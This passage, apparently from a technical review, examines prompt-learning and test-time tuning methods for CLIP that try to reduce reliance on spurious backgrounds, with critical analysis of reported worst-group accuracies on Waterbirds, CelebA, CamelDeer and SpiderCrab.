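Mertia and colleagues avoid using groups. They look for pairs of training images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared a background, an object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. Learning a linear map that pushes such pairs apart gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%. Another option is to find the shortcut first and then name it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a way to detect the concepts behind a frozen classifier's errors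 without attribute labels and to display the image patches that most activate each concept. A person who recognised water or trees in those patches could write the texts that DPT needs.

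## What learned prompts respond to, and methods that steer them away from the background

Worst-group accuracy shows which images a prompt gets wrong, but not why. To look for the cause, researchers have drawn heat maps over the images and translated soft prompts into lists of words. Neither technique can establish the cause of an error, because that requires an experiment that changes the suspected cue. Several methods are nevertheless based on the assumption that prompts fail because they respond to the background, and aim to correct this during training or separately for each test image.

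### Heat maps for birds and blond hair

Jiang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions contributing to a class score, to compare three classifiers on CLIP ResNet-50. In their examples, the zero-shot classifier responds to the bird on Waterbirds but to facial features other than hair on CelebA. CoOp's maps highlight neither the bird nor the hair. The maps for DPT, their own prompt learning method, which uses inferred groups, highlight both more strongly.

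Grad-CAM starts from the grids of features that a late layer of the image encoder computes. If $A_k$ is the grid for feature *k* and *s* is the score of one class, the heat map is

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \text{average of } \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k} \text{ over the grid}$$

The zero-shot classifier and CoOp use the same frozen image encoder, so their grids are the same. The weights $\alpha_k$ differ because the score depends on the class embedding, so the maps can show a real difference between two prompts.

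However, the differences in worst-group accuracy don't match the maps. On ResNet-50, the zero-shot classifier's maps cover the bird, yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 40.0%, below CoOp's 49.1%. On CelebA, both classifiers' maps miss the hair, but the zero-shot classifier's worst-group accuracy is nearly twice CoOp's.

One possible reason is that a Grad-CAM map usually explains the score of a single class, while the prediction depends on the difference between two scores. If a lake raises the scores of "waterbird" and "landbird" equally, it appears in both maps but has no effect on the prediction. The maps are also coarse. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of CLIP ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so hair and forehead can share a cell. Finally, a map shows only where the evidence is, so a bright spot on a face could mean that the classifier responds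 to gender, age or make-up.

### A soft prompt in words

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes CoOp's class embeddings with ordinary words. Its method, PromptSpLiCE, takes the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of image captions and embeds each one with CLIP's text encoder. It then subtracts the average word embedding from every word and class embedding and scales the results to length one.

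Next, it approximates each class embedding $\tilde w$ as a sum of word embeddings $\tilde c_j$ with non-negative coefficients $b_j$:

$$\min_{b \ge 0}\ \frac12\Big\lVert \sum_j b_j \tilde c_j - \tilde w\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j b_j$$

The penalty λ sets most coefficients to zero. Comparing the words with the largest coefficients before and after training gives a description of what CoOp changed.

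Kamiya and colleagues trained CoOp on CLIP ResNet-50 with 16 images per class, starting from "a photo of a", on the 11 datasets common in prompt-learning research. On average, 1.6 of a class's top 10 words stayed in the top 10, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. The change was largest on EuroSAT's satellite photographs, where 0.3 words stayed in the top 10, and smallest on OxfordPets, where 3.1 did.

Many of the new words make little sense. For EuroSAT's "annual crop land", "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops" in the top 10. For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" rose. "Baseman" also rose for the texture class "lined" in a different dataset, so its rise may reflect a general effect of CoOp training on embeddings rather than anything about farmland.

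It is unknown whether any of these changes are spurious, because Kamiya and colleagues don't label concepts as spurious and their 11 datasets have no groups to test this on. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, report that vision-language models rely too much on a few spurious attributes. In Kamiya and colleagues' examples, the clearest candidates for such attributes fell in rank during training: "wrist" for the class "watch", and "brides" and "vows" for "bridegroom". These are selected examples, but they give no sign that CoOp came to rely more on a class's typical surroundings.

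The word lists are also unstable. Kamiya and colleagues point out that many words have similar embeddings, so one can replace another in the solution even if the prompt has barely changed. A full description needs about 450 words, and the top 10 are only a small part of it. Even the full description has a cosine of 0.98 with the original embedding, so the two are 0.2 apart, and an image's score could change by up to 0.2. The scores of two classes in the report's first example differ by only 0.02, so a list that looks accurate can still describe a classifier that makes different predictions.

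Another limit is that PromptSpLiCE describes each class separately. If training adds the same vector to every class embedding, the lists change even though the classifier's decisions stay the same, apart from small effects of rescaling. For a two-class task such as Waterbirds, describing the difference $w_1 - w_0$ would be more useful.

Across the 11 datasets, accuracy tended to rise more where the word lists changed more (correlation 0.64). EuroSAT, where accuracy rose by 60.3 points, may account for much of this correlation, and Kamiya and colleagues call the result exploratory. They measured average accuracy, not worst-group accuracy.

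Their analysis of the loss is more relevant to backgrounds. For an image embedding *z* and a class embedding $w_k$, the effect on the loss of adding a little of concept *c* to that class is proportional to

$$\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,\big[\,z\cdot c - (z\cdot w_k)(w_k\cdot c)\,\big]$$

The second factor is largest for concepts that the image contains and the class embedding does not. Suppose the image has a cosine of 0.25 with the class "waterbird", 0.26 with the concept "bird" and 0.20 with "lake". If the class embedding has a cosine of 0.8 with "bird" and 0.3 with "lake", the factor is 0.06 for "bird" and 0.125 for "lake". Adding "lake" would reduce the loss on this image about twice as fast as adding "bird", even though the image matches "bird" better.

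Images of landbirds on lakes would have the opposite effect, but the Waterbirds training set has few of them. Kamiya and colleagues also stress that their formula is not the gradient CoOp follows, since CoOp changes only the context vectors. The formula explains why using the background could lower the loss, but it doesn't show that CoOp uses the background.

### Removing the background from the image

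Removing a suspected cause is a better way to test it. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this for the zero-shot classifier on CLIP ViT-B/32 in *Spurious Feature Eraser*. They used image generators to make two test sets with misleading backgrounds. CamelDeer shows camels on grassland and deer in deserts, and SpiderCrab includes spiders on beaches.

The zero-shot classifier correctly classified 42% of the spiders on beaches, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted the beach. When a segmentation model masked everything except the animal, worst-group accuracy rose to 90%. The maps suggested that the beach caused the errors, and the rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence of this.

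On Waterbirds, the same treatment raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.0% to 51.5%, and from 32.9% to 40.8% on ViT-L/14. The background therefore seems to explain a minority of the zero-shot classifier's errors there. Masking may also introduce errors, because it can cut off parts of a bird and produces images unlike ordinary photographs. But the result fits the earlier suggestion that the word "waterbird" alone gives CLIP too little information about which birds belong to the class.

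These experiments don't cover learned prompts, and neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kamiya and colleagues ran a comparable test on CoOp. Waterbirds would make one easy. One could paste each bird onto both backgrounds and compute

$$(w_1-w_0)\cdot\big(f(x_{\text{water}})-f(x_{\text{land}})\big)$$

with every embedding scaled to length one. This is how far the background alone moves the score. Comparing its average before and after training, relative to the effect of changing the bird, would show whether CoOp had come to rely more on the background.

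### Separating features during training

In *Amend to Alignment*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue that prompt tuning fails on shifted data because it aligns the text with spurious features from the image background as well as with useful ones. Their method, CoOPood, passes the image embedding through two small projection layers, one for "invariant" features and one for spurious ones. Training pulls the text embedding towards the first projection and pushes it away from the second.

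If the first projection is a matrix Φ, the score of class *k* becomes

$$w_k\cdot \Phi z = (\Phi^{\top} w_k)\cdot z$$

CoOPood still produces a linear classifier on the frozen image embedding, but the classifier's weights no longer have to be outputs of the text encoder. It can therefore produce classifiers that CoOp can't, which could help or hurt worst-group accuracy.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on various datasets with distribution shifts. Jiang and colleagues cite them for the claim that prompt tuning sharply lowers accuracy for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. But in Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, CoOp raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for four of six backbones.

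Rahman, Yaqub and Mahapatra (2025), in *DiMPLe*, extend this separation to the text. They use trainable vectors in both encoders, as in MaPLe, and split each image and class-text embedding into an invariant part and a spurious part. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log p_{\text{inv}}(y\mid x)}_{\text{classify}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{sp}}\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}\big)}_{\text{make spurious part uninformative}} + \beta\,\underbrace{I\big(z_{\text{inv}};z_{\text{sp}}\mid y\big)}_{\text{keep parts independent}}$$

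Here $p_{\text{inv}}$ and $p_{\text{sp}}$ are the class probabilities from the two parts. The second loss is zero when the spurious part gives every class the same probability. The third measures how much information the two parts share among images of the same class. According to the supplement to *DiMPLe*, CoOPood uses a similar independence term, but only for image features.

These losses don't identify the background as spurious. If the spurious projections produce the same output for every image and class, the second and third losses are zero, leaving only the ordinary classification loss on the "invariant" part. If the background predicts the label for 95% of training images, this loss rewards keeping background information in that part. Training may still find a more useful separation, but the losses don't require it.

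The first two result columns below come from training on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and testing on both halves. The last two come from training on ImageNet. All four columns use CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Base classes | New classes | ImageNet | Mean of four shifted versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.3% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| CoOPood, run by Rahman and colleagues | 60.8% | 29.0% | 38.7% | 28.0% |
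| DiMPLe | 76.1% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 56.2% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise DiMPLe's gain of 44 points over CoOPood on new classes, but their CoOPood baseline almost certainly went wrong. On the base classes of Caltech101, an easy dataset, it scored 26.1%, compared with 96.8% for the zero-shot classifier. DiMPLe itself was slightly less accurate than the zero-shot classifier on new classes and on the shifted versions of ImageNet. MaPLe, which DiMPLe builds on, had higher accuracy on both base and new classes in Ding and colleagues' comparison.

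On CelebA, DiMPLe reached 70.0% worst-group accuracy without group labels in training, compared with 31.1% for CoOPood. This is far above the 22% to 32% that ordinary CoOp prompts scored in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but far below the 88% to 91% of prompts trained with group weighting. Rahman and colleagues give no zero-shot score for comparison.

They may also have used a different version of CelebA. They write that non-blond women make up 3.9% of the data and non-blond men 73.9%, whereas the usual training set has 44% and 41%. Their figures are closer to the group proportions in Waterbirds. Unless the description is wrong, their scores aren't comparable with others on CelebA.

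*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) separates prompts instead of features. It trains a pool of decoy prompts to pick up shortcuts so that a separate target prompt can learn more general features. The decoys did well on base classes and much worse on new ones, which shows that a prompt can classify the training classes with features that don't transfer. As with CoOp's overfitting, though, the poor transfer could come from relying on backgrounds or on fine details of the objects.

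### Splitting the picture into foreground and background

Segmentation provides the information missing from DiMPLe's losses. *Decouple before Align* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a photograph shows an object and its surroundings, while the text mostly names the object. Matching the whole photograph to the text can therefore lead the model to attend mainly to the surroundings. The method uses coarse and fine segmentation cues to split the visual features into foreground and background, then aligns the two parts separately.

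*FVG-PT* (2026) adds a similar correction to prompts already trained with CoOp or another method. It takes a foreground view of each image and trains an extra module to focus visual attention on the foreground. A gate estimates how reliable the foreground view is, because segmentation can miss part of an object or select the wrong one.

Separating foreground from background suits Waterbirds exactly, because the misleading attribute is the background. It would do little on CelebA, where the misleading attribute is gender, which is visible in the same face as the hair. A foreground mask could even remove helpful context while leaving gender visible. Higher average accuracy from focusing on the foreground would therefore not be evidence of higher accuracy for blond men.

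### Tuning the prompt on one test image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) needs no training set. It adjusts a hand-written prompt separately for each unlabelled test image. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, set out the procedure, which in their experiments works as follows:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image and add the original, for 64 views in total.
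2. Classify every view with the current prompt and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions.
3. Average the predictions of these views and change the prompt by one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average.
4. Classify the image with the changed prompt.

Like the zero-shot classifier, TPT doesn't use the task's training set, so it can't learn a correlation from it. It also resets the prompt for each image. But it can strengthen a bias that CLIP already has.

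The case of two classes and one view shows why. Let *m* be the difference between the two class scores divided by the temperature, so that the probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The entropy *H* then changes with *m* at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy moves *m* further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. The update therefore increases confidence in whichever class is already ahead, even if that class is wrong.

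With many views, TPT can change the prediction, and the direction of the change depends on the most confident views. In an invented example, an image shows a landbird on water, and CLIP gives "waterbird" a probability of 45% for the whole image, 30% for crops of the bird and 95% for crops of the water. TPT keeps the water crops because their entropy is the lowest, at 0.20, compared with 0.69 for the whole image and 0.61 for the bird crops. The update then raises the waterbird score of images with water, which can make a correct prediction wrong.

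Song and colleagues show real examples of confident errors. CLIP correctly recognised a petunia with 40% confidence, but after TPT it predicted garden phlox with 91%. TPT also changed a prediction from schooner to ketch, raising confidence from 54% to 84%. In both cases the model confused similar classes rather than being misled by the background, but the examples show that entropy can fall even when the prediction is wrong.

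### Erasing the background's effect

Spurious Feature Eraser, or SEraser, applies the opposite objective to the background. Ma, Zhu and colleagues take an auxiliary image that contains the features to ignore and tune the prompt until its predictions for that image are as close as possible to uniform. For two classes and an auxiliary embedding $z_e$, a uniform prediction means

$$(w_1-w_0)\cdot z_e = 0$$

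If the test image's embedding is the sum of a bird part and a background part, and $z_e$ is the background part, the background no longer affects the prediction. SEraser resembles Orth-Proj, which removes a background direction described in text, but SEraser takes the direction from the test image.

A prompt could meet this objective by making all class embeddings identical, which would leave the classifier unable to tell the classes apart. In the group experiments, SEraser therefore also lowers the entropy of predictions for the features it should keep and randomly varies the images. The entropy term can still make CLIP more confident in a mistake about the bird itself.

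The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32. The BiPrompt row comes from *BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026), and the other rows come from Ma, Zhu and colleagues.

| Method | Uses segmentation | Waterbirds | CamelDeer | SpiderCrab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 40.0% | 66.4% | 42.0% |
| TPT | No | 34.4% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| Zero-shot, background masked | Yes | 51.5% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
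| SEraser | Yes | 65.3% | 91.6% | 94.7% |
| BiPrompt | Yes | 66.6% | 92.8% | 95.4% |

TPT lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CamelDeer but raised it by 30 points on SpiderCrab. Ma, Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to TPT's assumption that the views CLIP is confident about show the object. In one of their camel examples, CLIP was more confident about the desert than about the animal. On SpiderCrab, CLIP was presumably confident and correct more often about crops of the animal.

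TPT's results on shifted versions of ImageNet don't reveal this problem. In Song and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/16, TPT raised average accuracy on the four versions from 57.2% to 60.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A by seven points.

SEraser had an advantage because it used a segmentation model to locate the object, with bounding boxes imitating an expert's annotation. The fairest comparison is therefore with masking, which used the same kind of information. SEraser beat masking by 14 points on Waterbirds and by about four on each of the other datasets.

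SEraser's gains may come partly from correcting a general preference for one class, as well as from removing the background's influence. The zero-shot average on CamelDeer was 83.2%. If the test set has two equal groups, one for each animal, the better group must have had 100% accuracy even though its backgrounds were misleading too. That would mean the classifier generally favours one animal. SEraser could correct this because requiring the classes to tie on the background also removes any class preference that is the same for every image.

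On ViT-L/14, SEraser raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 32.9% to 58.9%. Jiang and colleagues got about the same result with an ordinary CoOp prompt and 28 points more with their DPT prompt, but SEraser works at test time and uses no labelled images. On BLIP-2, another vision-language model, SEraser's worst-group accuracy was 34.7%, slightly below masking, and average accuracy fell by two points.

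SEraser can also work without segmentation by using corner patches of the test image, or similar images from unrelated datasets, as its auxiliary images. Ma, Zhu and colleagues tested this on difficult classes from three ordinary datasets. Average accuracy was 40.5% with both kinds of auxiliary image, compared with 25.8% for the zero-shot classifier and 29.3% for TPT. On ImageNet-A, SEraser and TPT tied at 49.7%. These results don't measure worst-group accuracy or show how well corner patches would work on Waterbirds.

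### BiPrompt's correction to the text

BiPrompt adds a correction on the text side. It replaces each class embedding with a mixture of that embedding and the average over all classes:

$$\hat w_k = a\,w_k + (1-a)\,\bar w$$

Gupta and colleagues tune the mixing weight *a* on the test image, with the aim of reducing the influence of strong class names. With two classes, however,

$$\hat w_1-\hat w_0 = a\,(w_1-w_0)$$

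A positive *a* makes the classifier more or less confident but can't change a prediction. Rescaling the embeddings to length one makes no difference either, because both mixtures have the same length. Waterbirds, CamelDeer and SpiderCrab all have two classes, so any gain on them must come from something else. Gupta and colleagues also tune "normalisation weights", which they don't define.

On the image side, BiPrompt uses Grad-CAM to divide the picture into regions to keep and regions to suppress. This is risky because Grad-CAM highlights what the classifier currently uses, which for the spiders on beaches was the beach. Gupta and colleagues instead used a segmentation model to isolate the background in the experiments on the three group datasets.

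The loss as printed also subtracts the cosine between the predictions for the background and the full image, so minimising it makes the two predictions more alike, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Reversing the sign would reward background predictions that confidently favour the other class, rather than ones that favour no class. The total loss includes cross-entropy too, which normally needs a label, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain what serves as the label at test time.

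BiPrompt's worst-group scores are 0.7 to 1.3 points above SEraser's. On Waterbirds, each score has a sampling error of about 1.9 points if the worst group has 642 images. Because the lead is so small and BiPrompt's method is so unclear, the results are weak evidence that correcting the text adds anything.

### Confident mistakes and a memory of earlier images

Song and colleagues use "bias" to mean confident but wrong predictions, not reliance on a spurious attribute. For each class, their method, D²TPT, stores up to three embeddings of earlier test images with especially confident predictions and uses their average to adjust the prediction for a new image. It also gives more weight to views that resemble one another and encourages agreement between image and text embeddings. Its trainable vectors shift the encoders' outputs, so they are not soft prompts in CoOp's sense.

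On ViT-B/16, D²TPT averaged 65.3% on the four shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 57.2% for the zero-shot classifier and 60.8% for TPT. On ten other datasets, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 63.6% and 65.1%. Without the parts meant to reduce bias, the method kept most of this improvement, scoring 64.6% on the ImageNet versions and 67.1% on the other datasets, probably helped by class descriptions that GPT-4 wrote.

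Song and colleagues report average accuracy, so the effect on minority groups is unknown. D²TPT's memory could hurt these groups. Unlike TPT, which resets after each image, D²TPT carries information forward and can therefore pick up correlations from the test images. If the images it most confidently classifies as waterbirds all show water, its stored average for "waterbird" will also reflect the water background, and the method will use that average to classify the next landbird on a lake.
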